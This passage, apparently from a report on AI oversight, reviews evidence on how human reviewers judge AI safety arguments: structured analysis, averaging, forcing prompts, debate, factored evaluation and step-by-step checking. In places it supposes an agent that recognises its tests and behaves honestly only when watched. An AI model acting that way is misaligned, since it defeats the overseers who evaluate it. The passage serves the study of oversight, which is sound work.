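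The six cases formed three pairs with the same evidence but the hypotheses swapped, so a consistent person would have given swapped answers. The answers to paired cases differed by 22 points on average with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also shifted their ratings towards the claims of an informant they considered no better than a coin toss, by about a third as much as they did for a perfectly reliable one. In an AI safety review, a reviewer could likewise give weight to a test they know is uninformative, simply because it has a row in the matrix.

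### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' judgments mathematically after collecting them. They first replaced each analyst's probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the closest valid set takes 5 points off each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Another method is to divide each number by the total, which gives about 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%. They then took the plain average of the corrected answers from all fifty analysts.

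The table compares the results. The rows for equal probabilities and population shares follow from the figures in the exercise and show how well someone could have done without looking at the captive's traits.

| Source of the probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Individual analysts, uncorrected | 0.23 |
| Individual analysts, corrected to the closest valid set | 0.15 |
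| 25% for every tribe | 0.13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |
| Average of all fifty corrected answers | 0.09 |

Correction and averaging together removed 61% of the error, far more than anyone could attribute to ACH. Correction helped ACH users about twice as much as the others, and afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. So most of the ACH group's apparent disadvantage came from probabilities that were too high overall.

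But the table also shows that the analysts' initial accuracy was low. Even after correction, the typical analyst did slightly worse than someone who gave every tribe the same chance, and the average of fifty analysts only just beat copying the population shares from the page. Part of the improvement is automatic. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a comparable amount, because the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is not a bad answer to this problem.

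Correction doesn't change which tribe an analyst considers most likely, so it cannot help an analyst who has picked the wrong one, but averaging several analysts' answers can. As Mandel and colleagues averaged more analysts, the ranking of the tribes moved steadily closer to the correct one, which did not happen when they averaged random numbers. Averaging two or three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent brought no further gain.

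For a safety review, this suggests asking three people to each give a probability before they discuss the argument, then averaging the three numbers. This takes little more effort than having three people read the argument, which many organisations would want anyway. Averaging will not remove an error that all three share, such as believing that the agent could not recognise its tests. The evidence comes from one problem about one captive, so the size of the gain could be quite different on other problems.

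Real forecasting offers some support. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a prediction market inside the American intelligence agencies that combined analysts' forecasts and showed them the result. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than analysts' conventional forecasts of the same events. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for bringing forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together. Overseers can adopt the averaging more easily than the feedback that forecasters get, because the questions in a safety argument seldom have answers that anyone can look up six months later.

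### How a careful procedure can add error

A technique that divides one judgment into many gives people more chances to be inconsistent. The tribe matrix alone has 48 cells. Karvetski and Mandel report that Chang and colleagues (2018) called the intelligence agencies' failure to consider this drawback "noise neglect."

Some of the noise should cancel out, since a rating that is too harsh in one row may offset one that is too lenient in another. But people also differ in how they use the whole scale. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, and each gives A a total of −5. They also agree that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B, and differ only in what they call "highly inconsistent", which is rated −2. The first uses that rating for all three items and gives B a total of −6, the second uses it for two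 and gives B −5, and the third reserves it for extreme cases and gives B −3. Under ACH, the first analyst should therefore favour A, the second should consider the two tied, and the third should favour B. (The paper's wording reverses the first and third verdicts.)

The notes on the tribe exercise suggest that this is a problem in practice. Only five of the 34 analysts whose scoring Dhami and colleagues could check applied their scoring rule consistently. Four of those five chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29. Five people are too few to prove much, and general carefulness may explain both the consistency and the accuracy. Still, clearer definitions of the ratings would be an easy improvement.

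Techniques can also overcorrect. ACH, for example, has people ignore supporting evidence to keep them from relying on it too much. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that she tends to trust fluent arguments might start to distrust all well-written arguments, including sound ones.

A procedure can even strengthen a mistake it was not designed to address. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. People using ACH would probably also treat honesty tests built from one template as independent evidence. In the same experiment, people's probabilities became less coherent after they used ACH, and the averages of their answers became less accurate.

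Karvetski and Mandel also suspect that following the steps takes attention away from the subject. If so, ACH would hinder the best analysts most and might help the weakest. That would fit the battleship experiment, where only beginners seemed to benefit, but the pattern needs testing in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

### The value of a written record

The best defence of structured techniques may be that they have benefits besides accuracy. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that their main value is in making reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A structured assessment leaves a record that others can review and revise as events develop, and he adds that such reviews give analysts the feedback they need to improve. He also claims that the discipline reduces the risk of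 catastrophic misjudgment, but none of the three experiments tested this.

The tribe exercise partly supports the argument about records, because the ACH users' more thorough notes would give an auditor more to examine. But nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Dhami and colleagues see this as a problem for auditing, because an analyst's inconsistency makes the source of an error hard to find.

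Such a mismatch isn't always a fault, since an analyst may be right to overrule a misleading count. The matrix also lets an auditor see the mismatch and ask about it. But a manager might take a complete matrix as proof that the conclusion came from it, so a reviewer who overrules her matrix should have to write down why. The three experiments measured only the people who filled in the matrix, so it would also be worth testing whether auditors catch more bad conclusions when they have it.

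### Other techniques

The evidence on techniques other than ACH is harder to assess. Coulthart's 2017 review covered 12 core techniques and judged that ACH had a highly credible evidence base. Mandel and colleagues reject this because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and seldom measured accuracy. Later trials support their view. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a broader study that also covers 12 core techniques, describes its evaluation as "a modest attempt". Neither the review nor this study gives an overseer much reason to choose, say, devil's advocacy over a key assumptions check.

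Some simpler methods have done better than ACH in the research that Dhami and colleagues review. In a 1984 study, people were less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence when they imagined how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. A safety reviewer could do this by asking whether she would have accepted thirty artificial tests as decisive if the agent had failed them. In a 2007 study, people gave more accurate and coherent probabilities when the question stated both possibilities, as in "how likely is it that the agent is honest rather than dishonest?" A video game that explained confirmation bias and gave players personal feedback reduced the bias for at least two months.

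Training in probability has also had some success with analysts. In a 2015 study by Mandel, intelligence analysts worked through eight problems, and only 53% consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams, 83% did.

One small trial combined ACH with critical questions. Dhami and colleagues report that Murukannaiah and colleagues (2015) trained 20 students to use software for either ordinary ACH or a version with argument schemes added. Students using the extended version were asked to state their conclusions and premises and were given critical questions for assessing each argument. They searched more completely, made more of their assumptions explicit and reasoned more repeatably than students using ordinary ACH. These results are promising for combining the two kinds of aid, and repeatability is a weakness of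 ordinary ACH. However, thoroughness also improved in the tribe exercise without improving accuracy, and Dhami and colleagues consider it unclear whether the added questions would improve judgment accuracy or reduce confirmation bias.

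## What happens when people are made to question AI output

In the trials described so far, people mostly judged letters, puzzles and case files that other people had prepared. Researchers in human-computer interaction have run similar experiments on AI output, showing people a question or task on the screen as they make a decision. A forcing prompt is a question or task that a person must complete before accepting AI output. It is meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong output.

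### Where forcing prompts came from

Medicine and aviation were the first to use techniques that make people think before accepting an answer, such as a rule that a doctor must name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such techniques on AI advice under the name "cognitive forcing functions". They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait, or ask for the suggestion. These forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than showing explanations did.

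Explanations had been the usual remedy for overreliance on AI, but they can make it worse. People may see that there is an explanation and assume the system is competent, without weighing the explanation itself. They would be making the same mistake if they trusted a safety argument because it was long.

The forcing designs had two drawbacks. People tended to like and trust a design less the better they performed with it. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, and those people may be the reviewers who need help least.

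None of the three designs told people what to think about. Extra time alone may be enough when the question is about a meal, since most people know something about food, but it probably helps less with a long piece of model reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about which parts of a model's written reasoning depended on which others. Nobody got more than half of the questions right, and people who deliberated for longer did no better. If time alone helps so little, what people are told to think about matters more.

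### Questions that point to a flaw

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 204 people could judge whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. It compared giving them no feedback, an AI's explanation of its verdict, and the same information turned into a question. People recognised logically flawed statements significantly better with the questions than with the explanations or no feedback.

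One of the items reproduced in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* is the statement that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The system asked whether the failure of one British bill meant that other government actions would fail too. This is close to one of the critical questions for argument from example, which is whether the example is typical. A reader who considered only the system's question might not notice that the premise is also false, since the bill became law and was still in force in 2023.

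The experiment gives good evidence that a well-aimed question can work better than an explanation. It gives weaker support for lists of critical questions, because the AI in the experiment was always correct and each question pointed at the relevant step. A reviewer with a standard list has to find that step herself, and she can't count on an AI to locate the flaw every time.

The reported gain was for flawed statements only, so it doesn't show whether people got better at telling flawed statements from sound ones. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions made people more inclined to check other sources before making up their minds. That could be a healthy response to a bad argument or a general rise in doubt.

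### Questions about an AI's plan

The experiment most relevant to overseers used longer material. Many AI tools now write a step-by-step plan before producing a document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied whether forcing prompts about the plan help people notice problems with it.

They recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States and gave each of them five writing tasks. In every task, participants read a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance, so everyone judged the same output. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft:

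- In an analysis of product reviews, one step of the plan was wrong.
- In a rewrite of council minutes, the plan left out an essential step.
- In a news summary, the plan included irrelevant steps.

The other two tasks, a short library notice and a persuasive essay, had no planted error.

Participants rated how ready the output was, completed their prompt, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it raised no error where there was none. Each participant had one of four conditions throughout:

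- The assumptions prompt, given to 45 people, asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of the plan. It works like a key assumptions check on a single step.
- The "what if" prompt, given to 50 people, asked them to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Another 59 people answered both prompts, assumptions first.
- The remaining 60 people just clicked a button to proceed.

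On the three flawed tasks, people given the assumptions prompt wrongly accepted the output least often, and people given the "what if" prompt wrongly accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (χ² = 10.25, corrected p = 0.008, V = 0.19). V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, and for two groups of similar size, 0.19 means a gap of at most about 20 percentage points.

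Neither the assumptions prompt nor the "what if" prompt differed significantly from having no prompt. In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues write that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", which most readers would take to mean that it worked better than no prompt. The difference between the two prompts doesn't show that, because it could have come from a mildly helpful assumptions prompt or a mildly harmful "what if" prompt.

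The test also seems to have been run as though each person's three judgments came from three different people. The reported figures fit a sample of about 285 judgments, but the two groups contained only 95 people. Judgments by the same person tend to be similar, so the true p-value is probably higher than 0.008.

### A model that may be coded backwards

To deal with this problem, Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated judgments by the same person, differences between tasks, and participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. They report an odds ratio for accuracy of 0.45 for the assumptions prompt compared with no prompt (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75, p = 0.002). Taken literally, this result means that the prompt made people much less accurate.

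In the appendix, the researchers define the outcome as 1 when a participant was accurate and 0 otherwise, so the low value for the assumptions prompt would literally mean lower accuracy. That reading is probably wrong. The researchers interpret the low value as a lower likelihood of making a mistake, and they call the model's results consistent with the raw ones. Read literally, the two sets of results put the four conditions in exactly opposite orders.

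| Condition | Rank by raw accuracy | Accuracy reported from the model | Accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The model also reverses the difference between tasks. In the raw data, people were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, but the model gives those tasks the higher probability of an accurate response. Adjusting for background differences should not reverse the results in an experiment that spread people evenly across conditions. The simplest explanation is that the software predicted the probability of a mistake and the researchers labelled it as the probability of an accurate response.

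If so, the model estimates better results with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt, and the study is more encouraging than the raw comparison suggests. But other figures are also inconsistent. The appendix gives p = 0.33 for the assumptions prompt against no prompt after a correction for multiple comparisons, but that correction should turn 0.002 into about 0.01. The model also estimates a gap of 25 percentage points between the best and worst conditions, while the raw test implies a gap of about 13 at most. It would be unwise to use the model as evidence for or against the assumptions prompt until someone checks the coding and reruns the analysis.

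### Did the prompts improve discrimination?

The study included two tasks with no planted errors in the output, which many of the classroom trials lacked. On these tasks, people with no prompt wrongly rejected the output most often, and people with the assumptions prompt did so least often. Together with the fewer missed errors, this would suggest that people with the assumptions prompt were better at telling flawed output from sound output, but none of the differences in these false alarms was significant. One of the two tasks was also a 45-word warm-up notice, so the evidence on false alarms comes largely from a single essay.

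People changed their readiness ratings more often after the assumptions prompt than after the "what if" prompt or no prompt, but these differences disappeared in an adjusted model. Changing a rating is also a poor measure of success, because the new rating can be worse than the old one.

The assumptions prompt also gave participants more information about the plan than the "what if" prompt did. For each step, GPT-4o had written one real assumption and one distractor as answer options, and participants could also write their own. The "what if" prompt was a fixed template. The assumptions group's advantage may therefore come from the extra information rather than from thinking about assumptions, somewhat as participants in Danry's experiment received a question aimed at the flaw. A reviewer who has to list the assumptions unaided might do worse.

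In separate interviews, 12 people tried each of the two prompts and also worked without one. One had skimmed a draft and felt unsure how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led this participant to return to one step of the plan, which turned out to assume information that was not in the source material. Others found the "what if" prompt thought-provoking but tiring, and one said it interrupted their thinking. Many used it only to double-check the plan's logic, without working out what a change would do.

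### What users think of the questions

Participants' opinions did not match the prompts' effects. According to the abstract, users found the "what if" prompt more helpful even though it worked less well, but in the experiment the difference in helpfulness ratings between the two single prompts was not significant. People rated answering both prompts as significantly more helpful than answering either one, yet the group that answered both did not judge the output significantly better than any other group. In the interviews, half the participants preferred the assumptions prompt. Users did therefore rate a less effective procedure as more helpful, but that procedure was answering both prompts, perhaps because doing more work made them feel more thorough.

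Experts can find questions meant to prompt reflection less helpful. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine clinicians a tool that predicts how well three treatments for chronic back pain would work. The researchers had added questions about the case, such as whether a 47-year-old patient's age mattered, given a warning threshold of 50. The clinicians generally thought the questions would do little to help them reflect. They already considered some of the factors routinely and thought others, like age, were less important.

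They did see the questions as useful for novices and as reminders at the end of a long day. For instance, the tool took account of previous surgery, and a question about its date could reveal an operation from twenty years ago that a clinician might consider negligible. They also said good questions should fit the case, cover something outside the usual reasoning, have an answer the clinician can act on, come at the right time and not demand too much.

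These requirements are sensible, but the one about usual reasoning is hard to meet with any fixed list of questions. A safety reviewer who has answered the same six questions about fifty experts may no longer learn anything from them. Still, six clinicians' opinions of a prototype don't show how it would affect their decisions. Ghosh's results are also a reason not to choose questions by how much reviewers like them.

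Many users do seem to want the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict with one click in the same window. They overwhelmingly named this evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right and however certain it was. They used the evidence less often when the AI explained its answer in words, but turned to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

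Making evidence easy to open seems to matter. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which the evidence was behind links to outside pages, and people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In Ghosh's interviews, both prompts led people back to source documents, including some they had overlooked. Much of a good prompt's benefit may come from getting people to check the sources. If so, a company could make its reviewers' questions more useful by putting the test logs next to the claims that rest on them.

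### Whether the gains last

Ghosh's participants had their prompts in every task, so the experiment can't show what would happen without the prompts. The classroom trials gave mixed evidence on this.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and then judged new items alone. Their judgments were 21% more accurate on average with the chatbot's help. By week 4, however, they did 15.3% worse on the new items than in the first session, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fakes.

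The researchers also tested people alone at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, and found no significant change over the month. Participants apparently learned nothing lasting, but the evidence that the chatbot damaged their skills is weaker. Everyone used the chatbot, so boredom or differences between the items could explain some of the decline, and each person judged only four new items alone after a session.

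The chatbot in this study was built to argue with people who were wrong, using facts it had found online, and to tell the others they were right. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether gains from questions would last. They do show that performance with an aid can be a bad guide to performance without it.

Some kinds of help do seem to teach people. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary AI explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. The contrastive explanations improved people's own decision skills significantly more, without making their decisions less accurate. They show people where their reasoning is likely to go wrong, which is closer to an exchange of questions and answers than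 telling them the right answer.

An organisation that can keep its prompts on the screen has less reason to worry about reviewers' skills fading. The fading would matter more if reviewers also had to judge arguments in meetings or in documents outside the tool.

### Cross-examining one adviser or hearing two

A reviewer could also question the AI freely instead of using prepared questions. Research on scalable oversight has studied two relevant arrangements. In consultancy, a judge hears one adviser argue for an answer and, in some versions, can question the adviser. In debate, the judge hears two opposing advisers.

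The best-known results with human judges are from 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they could not read, relying on advisers who could read and quote it. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used a similar task with language models as advisers and both people and models as judges. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used only models and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the advisers saw.

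*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used models throughout. The table shows who judged in each case.

| Experiment | Judges | Advisers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | Models | 88% with debate, 60% with no adviser |
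| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Models | 76% with debate, 48% with no adviser |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Models | Small or no gains over consultancy when the judge could see everything |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Models | Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings |

The results with human judges are encouraging, but those judges couldn't read the story, so a debater could help simply by quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. A safety reviewer is between these two cases, because she may have access to all the logs but no time to read most of them. An opponent who pointed her to the right one could really help.

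In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues let a model judge question the advisers freely between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy, which they describe as consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings. This isn't very surprising, because a judge has to know where an argument is weak to ask a good question about it, and a single adviser arguing to win can give a fluent answer to a bad question. An opponent, by contrast, already has a reason to look for the weak point.

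In the main experiment, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Under consultancy, the first model also defended its solution. Under debate, a critic joined in and decided whether to agree. Elasky and colleagues scored judges with a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings of models, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. The critic made no real difference in the other two pairings.

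In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones at roughly the same rate, so they discriminated better between the two. One-sided defence instead made judges more likely to agree with the solution whether or not it was correct, which, in the terms used for human reviewers, means it raised their rejection threshold.

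Elasky and colleagues found that pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Once a critic was present, the judge also did much less checking itself and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The study had only five pairings, so these conditions are a hypothesis. All the tasks also had answers that a computer could check, which is not true of most safety arguments.

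People could easily make the second mistake too. A reviewer who receives a model's argument together with another model's criticism may feel that the checking has been done and fall back on heuristic judgment, deciding only which of the two fluent documents sounds more convincing.

The judges did about as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and left only the solution and the critic's opening statement. For a human reviewer with two days, one independent critique may therefore be a better use of time than a long cross-examination, provided she opens the evidence and checks what the critic says.

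## Judging a long argument one step at a time

A reviewer who gets a critique along with a long argument still has to read two fluent documents and decide which to believe. Factored evaluation avoids this by having a different person judge each step of the argument, seeing only the claim that the step is supposed to establish and the reasons for it. A fixed rule then combines their judgments into a verdict on the whole argument. This is a form of scalable oversight, because many people with a few minutes each could check an argument that no one person has time to read in full.

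For the forty-page safety argument, one judge might see only the claim that the agent could not tell its tests from real use, and the developers' evidence for that claim. Another might assume that the claim is true and that the agent passed 28 of 30 tests, and then estimate how likely the agent is to be honest in real use.

When each judge sees only one step of an argument, its overall length cannot impress them. They also cannot accept a weak step because the previous ten seemed careful. Someone judging a middle step may not know the final conclusion, in which case they cannot favour it. Judges can still be swayed, however, because a single step can sound confident and whoever judges the last step has to see the conclusion.

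### Does the whole argument carry readers along?

Hiding the rest of an argument makes sense only if seeing it distorts people's judgment of the steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in language models. The models looked for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions, sometimes with a reference answer. A false reference answer made them flag flawless solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion. When the false reference answer matched a solution's wrong conclusion, they flagged errors 39 points less often than with no reference answer. Information about the conclusion affected how the models judged the steps before it, much as Edwards and Smith's students found more fault with arguments whose conclusions they disliked.

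The evidence from people is more mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates exam problems too hard for them to solve, each with an AI's answer. Every participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The table shows three of the five groups, with 25 people in each. The last two columns follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

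| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.57 |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In these figures, people who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw arguments for both sides, but they were readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. The figures therefore don't support as sharp a contrast as Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that full reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell the difference. Readiness to accept answers is a problem for a safety reviewer, but the full reasoning also gave people useful information, and a judge who sees only one step loses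 some of that information along with the bias.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company check the results of an AI agent's web searches. When participants accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They judged 39% of wrong results correctly when they had a flowchart of the process, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Some participants also felt lost without seeing the process, and one complained that the list broke up the context.

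### Ought's experiment

The research organisation Ought tested factored evaluation directly, and William Saunders and colleagues reported the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020). An Ought employee read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the employee had to be at least 90% sure which. The employee then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotes. A second person rebutted each step with quotes chosen to undermine it. The judges never saw the review.

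Each argument came in three versions. At depth zero, judges saw only the claim. At depth one, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth two, some judges assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was, while others estimated how likely one subclaim was, given its quotes and rebuttals. The analysis covers 49 argument trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The trees had 207 depth-two steps in total, about four each, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments across all depths.

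Ought used what it calls a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a threshold. For example, if four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. A low percentile gives the most doubtful judges the most influence.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The table shows how well factored evaluation did at depth two under four settings. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted. The counts and d' are calculated from Ought's figures.

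| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 1.54 |
| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 24 of 25 | 15 of 24 | 1.43 |
| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 17 of 25 | 12 of 24 | 0.47 |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 24 | 0.32 |

Ought chose the setting in the top row after seeing the data, by searching for the highest recall with a precision above 0.80. The same search gave the depth-zero judgments a precision of 1.0, even though they were no better than chance, because one setting happened to accept just two claims and both were true. The 0.91 is therefore weak evidence. Ought itself calls the method brittle. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results did not show whether depth two was any better than depth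 one.

The experiment also had no group that read and judged a whole tree, so it gives some evidence that people can detect bad arguments from isolated steps, but none on whether this works better than reading everything. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said they had already learned too much about the tree.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Ought examined those made under the setting in the third row and lists nine false claims that passed, although its precision figure implies eight. Judges missed that key evidence was absent in eight of the nine, and eight of the nine contained steps that were too complex.

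One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited the film was spreading. Nothing showed that he was glad the political statement in particular was spreading, and in fact he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing rebuttals could not point out the missing evidence, because every rebuttal had to be a quote and no quote could show what the review left out.

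Judges also rejected 12 true claims under this setting. In half of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For instance, a reviewer might convey that a film is good through a paragraph about its heroine's bad week, without praising the film in any one sentence. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12, so a judge can reject a claim because the argument was divided badly, even when the argument itself is sound.

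### The arithmetic of the weakest-link rule

Ought's trees had about four steps, but a long piece of model reasoning might have 20. If each judge wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time, and the judges' errors are independent, a sound argument has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing all 20 steps. The judges would therefore reject about 64% of sound 20-step arguments.

Now suppose that one of the 20 steps has a flaw, which its judge catches 60% of the time. The argument passes only if that judge misses the flaw and the other 19 steps all pass. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.95¹⁹, or 15%, so the judges reject 85% of flawed arguments.

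That is a high rate, but many of the rejections happen for the wrong reason. In 25% of flawed arguments, the judge misses the flaw and somebody else rejects a sound step. These cases make up 29% of rejections of flawed arguments. A developer who repaired only the rejected steps would leave the flaw in place.

The table repeats the calculation for other lengths, with equally skilled judges throughout.

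| Steps in the argument | Sound arguments rejected | Flawed arguments rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 1.90 |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 1.20 |
| 20 | 64% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 92% | 97% | 0.42 |

The longer an argument is, the less an overseer learns from its rejection. Judges are 12 times as likely to reject a one-step argument if it is flawed as if it is sound, but for a 20-step argument, the ratio falls to 1.3. Acceptances remain equally informative at every length, because a sound argument is about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, but almost no 50-step arguments pass.

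More judges per step would help if their errors were independent. The next table shows three rules for a 20-step argument.

| A step fails if | Sound arguments rejected | Flawed arguments rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only judge rejects it | 64% | 85% | 0.67 |
| Two judges both reject it | 5% | 39% | 1.38 |
| At least two of three judges reject it | 14% | 69% | 1.61 |

The two-judge rule takes little extra work, since a second person looks only at steps that someone has already rejected, on average one step in a sound 20-step argument. But it lets most flawed arguments through, which would be unacceptable for a decision to release a dangerous agent. The three-judge rule does much better but needs up to 60 judgments.

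It also matters which steps the rule covers. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a system for automated fact-checking that splits claims into small facts and rejects a claim if any fact lacks support. The system performed slightly worse than checking whole claims. The paper attributes this to the rule, because some facts were hard to verify and not essential to the claim. In a safety argument with three separate lines of evidence, one weak line should lower confidence in the conclusion but should not be enough to reject it.

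### Studies of people checking model reasoning

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested people on reasoning written by models, or on edited versions of it. In all of them, each participant could see every step, so the experiments tested step-by-step reading rather than factored evaluation.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. Those who saw one step at a time, with colour-coded numbers and a summary of the problem, judged 80.6% correctly, and those who saw the steps as a graph judged 85.6% correctly. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, higher than all three averages.

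The students also had to say which step was wrong, and rejecting every solution would not have helped them do that. They found the exact step 79% of the time when they saw one step at a time and 66% of the time with ordinary text. This is good evidence that the display helped them find errors, although the colours and the summary may have helped as much as the separation of the steps. Each student saw only one sound solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

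False alarms were the main problem in a smaller experiment. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same model's reasoning in six formats. Participants saw errors in 7.7% of the correct examples when the reasoning was plain step-by-step text, and in 20.8% when the model had divided the problem into subproblems. They were also slightly worse at finding real errors with the subproblems (90.5% against 95.5%), yet more of them chose the subproblem format than any other as the best for locating errors.

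These percentages come from very few judgments. They match two false alarms in 26 examples and five in 24, so the difference could easily be chance. They still help show whether the 5% in the earlier calculation was realistic. The examples had about four steps each, so the false-alarm rates were roughly 2% and 6% per step. Even at 2%, judges applying the weakest-link rule would reject a third of sound 20-step arguments.

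Readers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The researchers left some explanations clean and altered the others. The last column compares each type of error with the clean explanations.

| Explanation | People who reported an error | d' |
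|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | |
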